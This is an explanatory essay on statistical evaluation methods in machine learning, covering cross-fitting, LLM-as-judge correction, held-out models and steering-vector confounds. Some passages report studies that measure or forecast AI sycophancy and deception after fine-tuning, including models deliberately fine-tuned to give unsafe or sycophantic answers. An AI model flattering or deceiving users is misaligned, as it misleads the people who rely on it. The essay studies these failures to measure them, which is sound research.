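| 16 | 13.2 | 0.7 | 12.5 |
| 64 | 7.1 | 1.3 | 5.8 |
| 250 | 4.5 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 0.8 |

Picking the winner helps, since its true lead is positive in every row, but with 16 examples nearly all of the apparent improvement is luck. A loop that runs for many rounds can also get stuck if it keeps the winner's lucky score as the score to beat, because a better rewrite may score lower. Rescoring the current instruction on the same fresh examples as its rivals avoids this.

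Leaderboards have the same problem. Suppose two models have true accuracies of 80% and 80.5%, a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and the errors in the two scores are independent. The worse model will rank first about 39% of the time, and the winner's score will be about 0.7 points too high on average, which is more than the gap between the models. If the models were 10 points apart, the better one would almost always win and the inflation would nearly disappear.

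*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) tests a correction for this on 3,000 simulated benchmarks for each of two gaps, 0.5 and 10 points. For every benchmark, it draws 2,000 smaller samples, each with $N^{0.9}$ of the $N$ questions (about 500 out of 1,000). The correction made the winning score less inflated, but nearly tied models remained hard to rank because telling which is better requires more questions.

A developer can also avoid an inflated score by cross-fitting the choice of prompt. She picks a prompt using each half of the questions and scores it on the other half. The average of the two scores estimates how well a prompt performs when she chooses it this way from half the questions. If she picks a different prompt on each half, the average is not the score of either one. To report the accuracy of the prompt she will use, she needs questions that had no part in choosing it.

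### Human labels that both train a judge and correct it

Developers often use a language model as a judge because human labels are expensive. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the usual set-up, in which a large set of replies has only the judge's verdicts and a smaller set also has human labels. Prediction-powered inference averages the judge's verdicts over the large set, then uses the small set to correct for the judge's average error.

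This works without folds if the judge was developed without the human labels. But the developer may want to use those labels to train the judge or choose its prompt, and the judge will then look too accurate on them. A judge that had memorised 200 labels would make no errors on them, so the correction would be zero however biased its other verdicts were.

Tijana Zrnic and Emmanuel Candès solved this with cross-prediction-powered inference, which divides the human labels into $K$ equal folds. For each fold $k$, one trains a predictor $f_{-k}$ on the other folds. The estimate of the average human label is

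$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_{-k}(\tilde X_i) \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{i \in I_k}\big(Y_i - f_{-k}(X_i)\big),$$

where $\tilde X_i$ are the $N$ unlabelled replies, $X_i$ and $Y_i$ are the $n$ labelled replies and their labels, and $I_k$ is fold $k$. The first part averages all the predictions on the unlabelled replies. The second adds the average error on labels that the predictor in question did not train on. If the labelled replies are a random sample from the same population, the predictions cancel on average and leave the true mean, however bad the predictors are.

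Suppose the developer wants to know what share of 10,000 replies are flattering, and people have labelled another 200 from the same source. She splits the labelled replies into two folds of 100. All the numbers are invented.

| Predictor trained on | Average prediction, 10,000 replies | Average prediction, other fold | Human labels, other fold | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold 2 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.30 | −0.06 |
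| Fold 1 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.27 | +0.02 |

The average prediction is 0.31 and the average correction is −0.02, so she estimates that 29% of the replies are flattering. The human labels alone give 28.5%. The gain, if there is one, is in precision. The variance of the new estimate is roughly

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y - f)}{n} + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{N},$$

compared with $\mathrm{Var}(Y)/n$ for the labels alone. If the predictions explain half of the variance in the labels, the standard error falls from about 3.2 points to 2.3. She would need about 390 human labels to do as well without the predictions. But predictions that explain nothing can add noise and make the interval wider.

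*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) audits language-model judges used to measure how well AI does occupational tasks. It used a related cross-fitted estimator to combine human ratings with the judges' predictions, but the resulting intervals for the average rating were 1.8% to 12% wider than those from human ratings alone. A 12% wider interval is as bad as losing about a fifth of the labels. Reducing the weight on the predictions didn't help consistently, and the judges predicted human ratings no better than a simple method based on the words in the reply.

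The same study found that a correction for one quantity may not work for another. It counted replies rated 7 or higher as acceptable. Applying this threshold to the judges' raw scores gave a median error of 24 percentage points in the share of acceptable replies. Adding a constant to the scores made the average rating almost exact, but the share of acceptable replies was still off by a median of 11.2 points and by as much as 35.2. Estimating the probability of acceptance directly reduced the largest error to 0.1 points. However, a constant estimate that didn't use the judges' scores did just as well, so an accurate overall average is no evidence that a judge can tell good replies from bad ones.

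### Can a second classifier find what the first got wrong?

Accuracy is also a poor measure of whether a classifier's probabilities are right. If coin tosses decide the labels, a classifier that always gives heads a 50% probability is exactly right, but it is no more accurate than one that always gives heads 100%. Chen and Lei designed the distinguisher test described earlier to tell these two classifiers apart.

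The distinguisher scores each held-out example twice, once with its real label and once with an artificial label drawn from the classifier's probabilities. The test statistic is the share of pairs in which an artificial version scores higher than a real one:

$$T = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j}\mathbb{1}\big[\,g(X_i, Y_i) < g(X_j, Y'_j)\,\big]$$

Here $g$ is the distinguisher, $Y_i$ is a real label, $Y'_j$ is an artificial one, and $m$ is the number of held-out examples. This fraction is also called the AUROC, and it reaches 1 if the distinguisher always separates real labels from artificial ones. In practice, no classifier is perfect, so the test checks whether $T$ exceeds the chance level of 0.5 by more than a chosen tolerance.

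With a single split, half the examples train the distinguisher and half test it. Cross-fitting with five folds trains each distinguisher on 80% of the examples and uses every example for testing. The larger training set helps as well as the larger test set, because a better distinguisher finds more errors. In simulations with 1,000 to 3,000 examples, the cross-fitted test detected a bad classifier more often than the single split at every sample size.

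The five distinguishers share most of their training data, so their results are not independent. The usual standard error still works for large samples if the distinguisher is stable, which roughly means that replacing one of $n$ training examples changes its scores by less than $1/\sqrt{n}$. Many methods based on averages are stable in this sense, since each example contributes only about $1/n$. The single split doesn't need this condition. In 500 simulations with a perfect classifier, the cross-fitted test wrongly rejected the classifier 3.6% to 5.2% of the time, close to the intended 5%.

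Chen and Lei then tested three classifiers on images of handwritten digits and of clothing. They trained each on 10,000 images and evaluated it on 60,000. The distance in the table is the largest tolerance at which the test still rejects the classifier, so lower is better.

| Classifier | Digits: accuracy | Digits: distance | Clothing: accuracy | Clothing: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 84% | 0.15 | 73% | 0.16 |
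| Random forest | 95% | 0.12 | 86% | 0.070 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 95% | 0.014 | 87% | 0.021 |

The random forest and XGBoost were equally accurate on digits, but the distinguisher detected the forest's artificial labels much more easily. Chen and Lei conclude that XGBoost fits the data better. That may be right, but their distinguisher was also XGBoost. The distance is only a lower limit on how wrong the probabilities are, and a distinguisher may miss errors that a classifier of the same kind tends to make. Repeating the comparison with another distinguisher would address this. Their experiments don't cover language models or other systems that generate text or images.

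### Cross-fitting as a step in training

Developers can also use cross-fitting when building a model. *Lightning OPD 2.0* (Wu, Han and Cai, 2026) uses it in on-policy distillation, where a student model generates answers, a teacher model scores every token, and training makes the student more likely to produce tokens that the teacher rates as probable. But the teacher may give a token a low probability because it would have phrased the sentence differently, and training is then wasted on making the student imitate the teacher's style.

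Wu and colleagues measure the disagreement on each token as the difference between its log-probability under the teacher and under the student before distillation. They assume that disagreement about style recurs across unrelated answers, whereas disagreement about reasoning depends on the problem. They therefore build two tables of average disagreement, one grouped by token and the other by the combination of position in the answer and how improbable the token was under the student. For each token, they subtract the mean of the two matching table entries from its disagreement and train on the remainder.

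If a token occurs in only one answer and that answer helps build the table, the token's entry equals its own disagreement, so subtracting that entry removes the teacher's advice along with the style. Wu and colleagues divide the prompts into five folds and correct each fold with tables built from the other four. Tokens missing from those four get the overall average. Their method keeps all answers to the same prompt in one fold, though this made no difference in their experiments, which used one answer per prompt.

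The next table compares three versions on two mathematics competitions, with two different students. The figures are percentages of solutions that were correct.

| Version | Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | Qwen3-4B, HMMT 2025 | Klear-8B, AIME 2024 | Klear-8B, HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No style correction | 59.6 | 34.6 | 80.6 | 62.9 |
| Correction without cross-fitting | 62.7 | 36.7 | 81.8 | 63.1 |
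| Correction with cross-fitting | 63.5 | 36.7 | 82.4 | 63.8 |

Most of the improvement comes from the correction, and cross-fitting adds between 0 and 0.8 points. AIME 2024 has 30 problems and each model attempted each problem 64 times, so 0.8 points is about 15 solutions out of 1,920, which could be chance. A small gain is to be expected because, with about 17,000 mathematics prompts, any single answer hardly affects the entry for a common token. Wu and colleagues describe cross-fitting here mainly as a safeguard.

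It probably matters more for *One Sequence Is Enough*, which has only 3,525 training answers from 51 language models. Each answer is a list of 294 integers that a model chose "on instinct". The final module learns how much weight to give each of the two encoders that score the candidate models. If it learned from scores on answers that the encoders had trained on, it would tend to favour whichever encoder had memorised more. With out-of-fold scores, it learns from each encoder's confidence and accuracy on new answers. A small mismatch remains because the finished system uses encoders trained on all the training answers, while the module learned from encoders trained on four fifths of them.

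The system named the right model for 92.72% of 756 test answers, compared with 91.27% for the best alternative, a difference of 11 answers. Accuracy rose to 97.12% when the system had four answers from the same model. The main comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of cross-fitting, because the alternatives differ in other ways. The data were split by answer, so all 51 models appear in both the training and test sets. That split is right for picking a name from a known list, but it doesn't test how the system handles a model that isn't on the list.

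### Holding out whole models and datasets

A claim about new models needs to be tested on models that were not used to form it. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) wanted to predict whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would make a particular failure, such as deception or sycophancy, more common. Their benchmark has 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure. They measured each failure with 200 multiple-choice questions before and after fine-tuning.

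Each case is a combination of a model, a dataset and a failure. Splitting the cases at random would put the same model and dataset on both sides, and a forecaster could do well by remembering that a certain dataset causes trouble. Chen and colleagues therefore held out the five most capable models and nine datasets:

| | 20 training datasets | 3 validation datasets | 9 test datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
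| 12 weaker models | fit the forecaster (2,336 cases) | make design choices | mixed |
| 5 stronger models | mixed | not used for the test | test (426 cases) |

They never used the mixed cases to fit or score a forecaster, but they did put some of them, the results for weaker models on the test datasets, into a reference table for two rival methods. This gave the rival methods an advantage, because they could look up how the same data had affected other models.

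Chen and colleagues' own forecaster is a logistic regression with four inputs: how often the failure occurred in the training cases, how often the model showed it before fine-tuning, and two ratings from language models that had read the dataset. It reached an AUROC of 0.801, meaning that about 80% of the time it gave a higher probability to a case where the failure emerged than to one where it didn't. Frontier language models asked directly for a forecast scored between 0.48 and 0.65. The forecaster's Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, was 0.134. Always forecasting 22%, the actual share of test cases in which the failure emerged, would give 0.173.

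Some of the pooled AUROC could come from differences in how common the failures are. Predicting from each failure's base rate alone gives 0.713, although base rates can't identify which dataset is dangerous. But when Chen and colleagues compared only cases of the same failure, a version with three of the four inputs still scored 0.800. All 16 failures appear in the training cases, so the test doesn't cover new kinds of failure.

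Validation data should hold out the same kind of unit as the test, as the choice of forecasting method shows. The validation set had new datasets but no new models, and on it more flexible methods beat logistic regression, with an AUROC of up to 0.95 against 0.92. On the stronger test models, logistic regression did better, with 0.79 against 0.74 to 0.77 for the flexible methods. Chen and colleagues had foreseen this and chose the method by leaving out one training model at a time, a comparison in which logistic regression also came first, though only narrowly.

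They counted a failure as having emerged only if it increased by more than harmless fine-tuning would explain. They disclose that one of the six datasets used to set that threshold was also a test dataset. Removing it from the threshold calculation changed 8 of the 426 outcomes and hardly affected the AUROC.

The uncertainty is probably larger than the reported standard error of about 0.027, because that figure comes from resampling the 426 cases as if they were independent, when they come from only 27 combinations of model and dataset. Chen and colleagues also repeated the analysis with 200 random splits that held out both models and datasets, and the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90, with a median of 0.82. Cross-validation that excluded each case's model and dataset from the fit again gave 0.801.

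Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, held out models to test a simpler rule. They fine-tuned five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers in one domain, such as medicine, and measured how often the behaviour appeared there and in another, such as do-it-yourself advice. They varied the learning rate, the amount of data and other settings. Across all these runs, the two rates followed approximately

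$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}}),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a rate into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. For example, if $\alpha$ were −0.5 and $\beta$ were 0.7, an unsafe rate of 50% in the trained domain would go with 31% in the other, and 84% would go with 58%.

When they fitted one line to all five models, $R^2$ was at least 0.9 in all 14 pairs of domains in their main comparison. They then left out every run of each model in turn, fitted the line to the other four, and predicted the missing model's rates. With 18 pairs of domains and five models, this gave 90 tests.

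| Held out | Behaviour | Tests | Median $R^2$ | Tests with negative $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | Unsafe | 50 | 0.67 | 7 |
| One model | Sycophantic | 40 | 0.94 | 0 |
| One model family | Unsafe | 40 | 0.65 | 6 |
| One model family | Sycophantic | 32 | 0.92 | 0 |

A negative $R^2$ means the line predicted worse than the held-out model's own average would have. The lowest $R^2$, −6.81, was for OLMo-3-7B with training on extreme sports and testing on cooking, where its unsafe rate hardly varied. The typical error there was 14.3 percentage points, not much above the median of 10.1 for unsafe behaviour, so the $R^2$ makes this case look worse than it was.

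Ordinary overfitting probably doesn't explain the fall in $R^2$ from 0.9 to 0.67, because a line has only two adjustable numbers. One cause is that the models don't all follow the same line. For one pair of domains, OLMo's slope was 0.16, while the other models' slopes were between 0.39 and 0.66. Holding out random runs would have hidden this, because other runs of the same model would have helped fit the line. The two $R^2$ values also aren't directly comparable, since the pooled one includes how well the line explains differences between models, while the held-out one covers only variation within a single model.

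A developer can use the line only after fine-tuning the new model and measuring its behaviour in the trained domain. Chen and colleagues' forecaster doesn't require fine-tuning the new model, but it predicts only whether a failure will become more common, not how common.

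## What can still go wrong when the sets are disjoint?

The guarantee that comes with splitting requires the test examples to be independent of those in G and P, as well as disjoint from them. It also requires that nobody adjusted the hypothesis after looking at T. Even then, the test can measure the wrong thing or have too few examples to support a conclusion.

### Examples that belong together

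In *Embedding Foundation Model Predictions in Discrete-Choice Models with Structural Guarantees*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied how people choose between options such as train and car. One of their datasets contains 10,719 answers to hypothetical travel questions, nine from each of 1,191 people. The researchers fed the predictions of a pretrained neural network into a standard economic model of choice. They cross-fitted those predictions with five folds, so no training prediction came from a network that had seen the answer being predicted.

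But the answers were divided at random, so for a given test answer, the network's data still included most of the same person's other answers. The network also saw each person's age, income and season ticket, which together can nearly identify someone. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with grouped folds, which keep all of a person's answers together, and divided the test data the same way. For a second dataset, of trips in London, they kept whole households together. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the network's predictions added to the economic model, with 95% intervals.

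| Data and network | Answers divided at random | People or households kept together |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss travel, Mitra | 12.6 (10.4 to 14.8) | 5.7 (2.6 to 9.2) |
| Swiss travel, TabPFN | 11.3 (9.2 to 13.5) | 6.8 (3.7 to 10.1) |
| London trips, Mitra | 2.1 (1.7 to 2.5) | 1.5 (0.9 to 2.1) |

With the random division, training on cross-fitted predictions instead of in-sample ones changed the accuracy by at most 0.3 points. Keeping all of a person's choices in the same set had a much larger effect. The higher accuracies from the random division are correct for predicting new choices by people already in the data, but too high for new people.

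*The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography* (2025) reports a similar problem with scalp recordings of electrical activity. Every model decoded the recordings more accurately when responses to the same stimulus could appear in both the training and test data.

For the flattery researcher, the equivalent of a person is a question worded in several ways. Suppose her 300 prompts are really 100 questions with three wordings each, and each fold contains one wording of every question. In the gradient example, part of each prompt's error would then belong to the question and recur in the other folds. If that part accounts for a share $\rho$ of the error variance, the errors in G and P no longer cancel:

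$$\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{e}_G\cdot\mathbf{e}_P] = \rho\,\frac{d\,s^2}{n}$$

With 100 prompts per set, 10,000 entries and $\rho = 0.5$, the inflation is 50. When the true value is 1, her estimate would average 51, compared with 101 if she had used identical prompts, so dividing the prompts would have removed only half of the inflation.

Grouped folds solve this, but the 300 prompts are still not independent. If the test scores for a question's $m$ wordings have pairwise correlation $\rho$, the variance of the overall average is $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times what it would be for unrelated prompts. With three wordings and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 2, so her 300 prompts give only as much precision as 150 unrelated ones. She should calculate her standard error by resampling whole questions.

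Other links between prompts are harder to see, such as a shared template or author. If one language model wrote all 300 prompts, they form a single group, and no arrangement of folds can show whether the result holds for prompts from anyone else. She would need several sources so she could hold out one at a time. Walsh and Barkett took a small step toward this by testing their direction on 28 prompts from another model.

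### Held-out items with the same confound

A steering direction can pass a test on held-out items because they share a format with the items that defined it. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) checked for this using a task in which a model reads about a situation and answers A for taboo, B for normal or C for expected. They computed directions from pairs of situations with different labels. In one pair, someone cooks on a boat, which is taboo if he is the engineer but expected if he is the chef. Steering worked on held-out situations, but "expected" had always been C, so the direction could have represented the meaning "expected" or just the letter C.

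Their test, Cross-Encoding Steering Evaluation, keeps the direction fixed and reassigns the letters on the same held-out items. The table gives the average effect in four models, measured in log-probability, after subtracting the effect of random directions of the same length.

| A, B and C now mean | Shift towards the original letter | Shift towards the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
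| taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |
| expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |

In the last two rows every label has a new letter, and steering moved the model away from the intended meaning. A rough calculation suggests that the directions still carried some meaning. Suppose steering raises the original target letter's score by $x$ and lowers the original source letter's score by $x$, and likewise raises and lowers the scores of the letters that now have those meanings by $y$. The two columns should then be $2x - y$ and $2y - x$. Solving for the last two rows gives $x$ of about 1.9 and 1.7, and $y$ of about 0.8 and 0.4.

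The result varied between models and tasks. When Gao and colleagues also changed the order of the options and replaced A, B and C with other symbols, Qwen followed the meaning more than the letter, while Llama, Mistral and Gemma did the opposite. On another dataset, of questions about whether actions are bad, ok or good, the four models on average followed the meaning more than the letter under all five new assignments. A researcher therefore can't assume in advance whether a direction follows the letters.

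They also found that multiple-choice scores can poorly predict what a model writes. A published sycophancy direction made open-ended replies 1.1 points more sycophantic on a ten-point scale but slightly lowered the multiple-choice score. A refusal direction raised its multiple-choice score a lot but did not increase refusals in open-ended replies.

A test set in which every item has the same correct answer can be even more misleading. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, asked a small Llama model whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. The model got all 4,957 contradictions wrong because it always answered "entailment". Steering it on those problems raised its accuracy to 100%. Testing it on more held-out contradictions would have seemed to confirm the repair, but a model that always answers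 "contradiction" would also get them all right.

Their test, Cross-Rule Transfer, applies the same steering to problems that the model already solves. On 500 of these, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, and the model wrongly answered "contradiction" 298 times. On the original problems, steering only the final answer token had the full effect, while steering only the written reasoning before it had none. Adding a constant to the score of the answer word worked as well as steering, so the vector had changed the answer without improving the reasoning.

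The evidence for this comes mainly from one model and one steering strength. A second model solved only 45.2% of the entailment problems unaided, too few for a proper test. Yuan and Vlachos also give conflicting accounts of weaker steering. They write that no strength fixed the contradictions without ruining the other answers, but one of their tables shows 100% accuracy on the source task at strengths from 0.25 to 1, below the 1.5 they used. Weaker steering might therefore have done less damage.

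Researchers can address a confound by testing on items where it and the hypothesis make different predictions. The flattery researcher could include corrections that begin with "Yes", such as "Yes, many people believe that, but it's wrong". She could also add prompts in which the user is right. Agreeing with a user who is right isn't flattery, so a direction that responds just as strongly in those cases probably represents agreement in general.

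A researcher can also vary the situation systematically. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) trains vectors meant to make a model acknowledge a cue in its reasoning. It trains vectors on each of four cues and tests them on all four, so 12 of the 16 combinations test a vector on a cue that was not in its training data.

### False discoveries on fresh data

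Splitting makes each test valid, but it doesn't correct for running many tests. Suppose the researcher tests 1,000 features on T at the 5% level, and only 20 really predict flattery. She should expect about 49 false positives from the other 980. Even if she finds all 20 real ones, about 71% of her discoveries will be false. The expected share of discoveries that are false is called the false discovery rate, and standard methods can keep it below a chosen level, such as 10%.

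*Causal Stability Selection* (Bargagli-Stoffi and Melikechi, 2026) shows that these methods can fail if the outcome they analyse is itself an estimate. The paper's goal is to find which patient characteristics change how much a treatment helps. Nobody can observe this benefit for a single patient, because each patient either gets the treatment or doesn't. An analyst therefore fits a formula for the benefit on one part of the data, applies it to the other part, and looks for characteristics related to the predictions.

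One simulation had 1,000 patients with 100 characteristics, ten of which mattered. Every method tested for controlling the false discovery rate exceeded its stated level, both with a single honest split and with two-fold cross-fitting. With the lasso, which doesn't guarantee any particular rate, more than 80% of the selected characteristics were false discoveries. Adding folds hardly helped.

A linear formula shows why a clean split isn't enough. Let $\gamma_j$ be the true influence of characteristic $j$ on the benefit, and $e_j$ the error in estimating it from the first part of the data. The predicted benefit for a patient in the second part is

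$$\hat\tau(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_j (\gamma_j + e_j)\,x_j.$$

If the analyst regresses these predictions on the characteristics, she gets back $\gamma_j + e_j$ exactly, because the predictions contain no new noise. A useless characteristic has $\gamma_j = 0$, but its $e_j$ is almost never exactly zero, so it appears to matter. She could have detected the error using the outcomes of the patients in the second part, but this procedure doesn't use them. Cross-fitting doesn't remove the error, because it combines predictions from several formulas whose errors don't cancel exactly.

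The flattery researcher would make the same mistake if she trained a judge on G, had it score the replies in T, and then searched for features of the prompts that predict the scores. She would learn what the judge responds to. Human labels on T would solve the problem.

Where no such labels can exist, Bargagli-Stoffi and Melikechi repeat the procedure on random subsets, usually 200, and fit a new formula each time. They keep the characteristics that are selected consistently, since one selected because of noise should rarely be selected again. In their simulations, this kept false discoveries at or below the target rate. In the linear case, with a target of 10%, it also found about 85% of the real characteristics. But the theoretical guarantee assumes that useless characteristics are selected no more often than they would be at random. That assumption could fail if the fitting makes the same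 mistake in every subset, for instance by selecting a useless characteristic that is correlated with a real one.

### A test set consulted too often

T also stops being independent if the researcher checks it after each revision and keeps the changes that help. In the earlier example, the best of 100 useless directions scored about 62.5% on 100 replies, but she can inflate the score further by using the results for all 100 directions. Suppose she reverses every direction that scores below 50% and lets all 100 vote on each reply. The directions now average about 54% on T, and if their errors are independent, the majority vote scores about 79%. On fresh replies it would still score 50%. Accepting many small changes because each one raised the test score has a similar effect.

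Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proposed a safeguard in *The reusable holdout*. The analyst never sees the test set and can only ask a program for results, such as the accuracy of a classifier. For each request, the program:

1. computes the result on both the training set and the test set;
2. returns the training result if the two differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold;
3. otherwise returns the test result with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.

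An analyst who isn't overfitting learns almost nothing about the test set, so she can keep using it. Once the budget runs out, she needs a new test set. In one simulation, 10,000 variables had no relation to the label, and the analyst kept those whose correlation with it had the same sign in both sets. A classifier built from 500 of them scored about 63% on an ordinary test set of 10,000 examples, but with the safeguard the reported accuracy stayed near the true 50%. The method suits large test sets, because with only 100 replies the added noise would hide most effects.

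Reusing test sets has done less harm to large public benchmarks than one might fear. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for two image benchmarks by following the original procedures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on one and 11 to 14 on the other, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. Each point gained on the old test corresponded to more than a point on the new one. If the gains had come from overfitting, they should have shrunk, so Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to slightly harder images. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and hidden test scores in more than 100 competitions and found little sign of substantial overfitting.

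This doesn't reassure me much about a test set of 100 prompts. Large benchmarks have thousands of examples, so each score contains little noise for a developer to exploit.

Researchers can also preregister a study by publishing the hypothesis, the statistic and the stopping rule, with a date, before they see the results. They can still explore the data later, but readers can tell which result was planned. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers large trials of heart treatments. Of 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of 25 published afterwards, when trials had to register that outcome in advance. Other things may also have changed, such as how much room new treatments had to improve on existing ones.

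Eftekharizadeh's experiment shows the benefit on a smaller scale, because the rule for a specific effect was fixed before the test set was opened. But a researcher can also preregister a bad design, such as one that puts paraphrases in different folds or gives every correct answer the same letter.

### When three sets are too expensive

With three equal folds, each direction and each fine-tuned model gets only a third of the data, even when the folds are rotated. In a single split, the held-out part may be too small to confirm even a result that is already known.

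The held-out set can be too small to test what the search finds. Bargagli-Stoffi and Melikechi used 603 patients from a cancer trial to search for characteristics that change a drug's effect, and held out 259 to check the results. The search selected five characteristics. Two were mutations in the KRAS gene, which doctors already knew predict resistance to this type of drug. In the held-out patients, only platelet count had an interval that excluded zero. These data could neither confirm nor reject the other four, including the KRAS mutations.

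Splitting can also be unnecessary. If the flattery researcher takes her direction and her layer from an earlier study based on other prompts, she doesn't need G and can divide all 300 prompts between P and T. Reusing data may do little harm if she fits something simple to plenty of it, as Walsh and Barkett did, but she can't count on that with 100 prompts.

**Selective inference** uses the same data for choosing and testing, then corrects for the choice. Suppose she reports an effect only if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens 5% of the time when there is no effect. If she observes 2.1 standard errors, the usual p-value is 0.036. But she would not have reported anything below 1.96, so the relevant question is how often a reported effect would be at least this large by luck:

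$$\frac{P(|Z| > 2.1)}{P(|Z| > 1.96)} = \frac{0.036}{0.05} \approx 0.71$$

So this result is not evidence of an effect. An effect of 4 standard errors would still have a corrected p-value of about 0.001. *Exact post-selection inference, with application to the lasso* (Lee, Sun and colleagues, 2016) derives such corrections for variables selected by the lasso. The method requires a mathematically defined selection rule, which is rarely possible when a researcher has looked through plots or fine-tuned a model several times. The corrected intervals can also be very wide when a result barely passed selection.

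**Data thinning** splits the information in each observation instead of dividing the observations. Suppose a measurement $X$ is normally distributed with a known variance $\sigma^2$. The researcher draws random noise $W$ with the same variance and a mean of zero, then forms

$$X^{(1)} = X + W, \qquad X^{(2)} = X - W.$$

Both have the same mean as $X$, and their covariance is $\sigma^2 - \sigma^2 = 0$, so for normal variables they are independent. She can choose a hypothesis with one and test it with the other. Each has a variance of $2\sigma^2$, so she loses as much precision as if she had halved the sample. But every unit appears in both parts, which helps if she has noisy scores for only 15 models and can't leave any out. Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to many other distributions in *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions*.

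If she assumes the wrong variance, the two parts are correlated and she is partly double dipping again. Activations are a bigger problem because the same prompt normally gives the same activation, so there is no measurement noise to divide. The variation comes from which prompts she happened to collect, and to thin it she would have to know how thousands of numbers vary together. Thinning works better for sampled replies, because she can choose prompts with one batch of replies and measure flattery with another. This protects her from luck in the replies, but she still doesn't know what would happen on other prompts.

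Collecting new data avoids most of these problems, if she can afford it. With 100 new prompts for T, she could put 150 of the original prompts in each of G and P, instead of 100. If different people write the new prompts, in a different format and after she has fixed her hypothesis, then shared authorship, format confounds and repeated looks are also less likely to affect the test.
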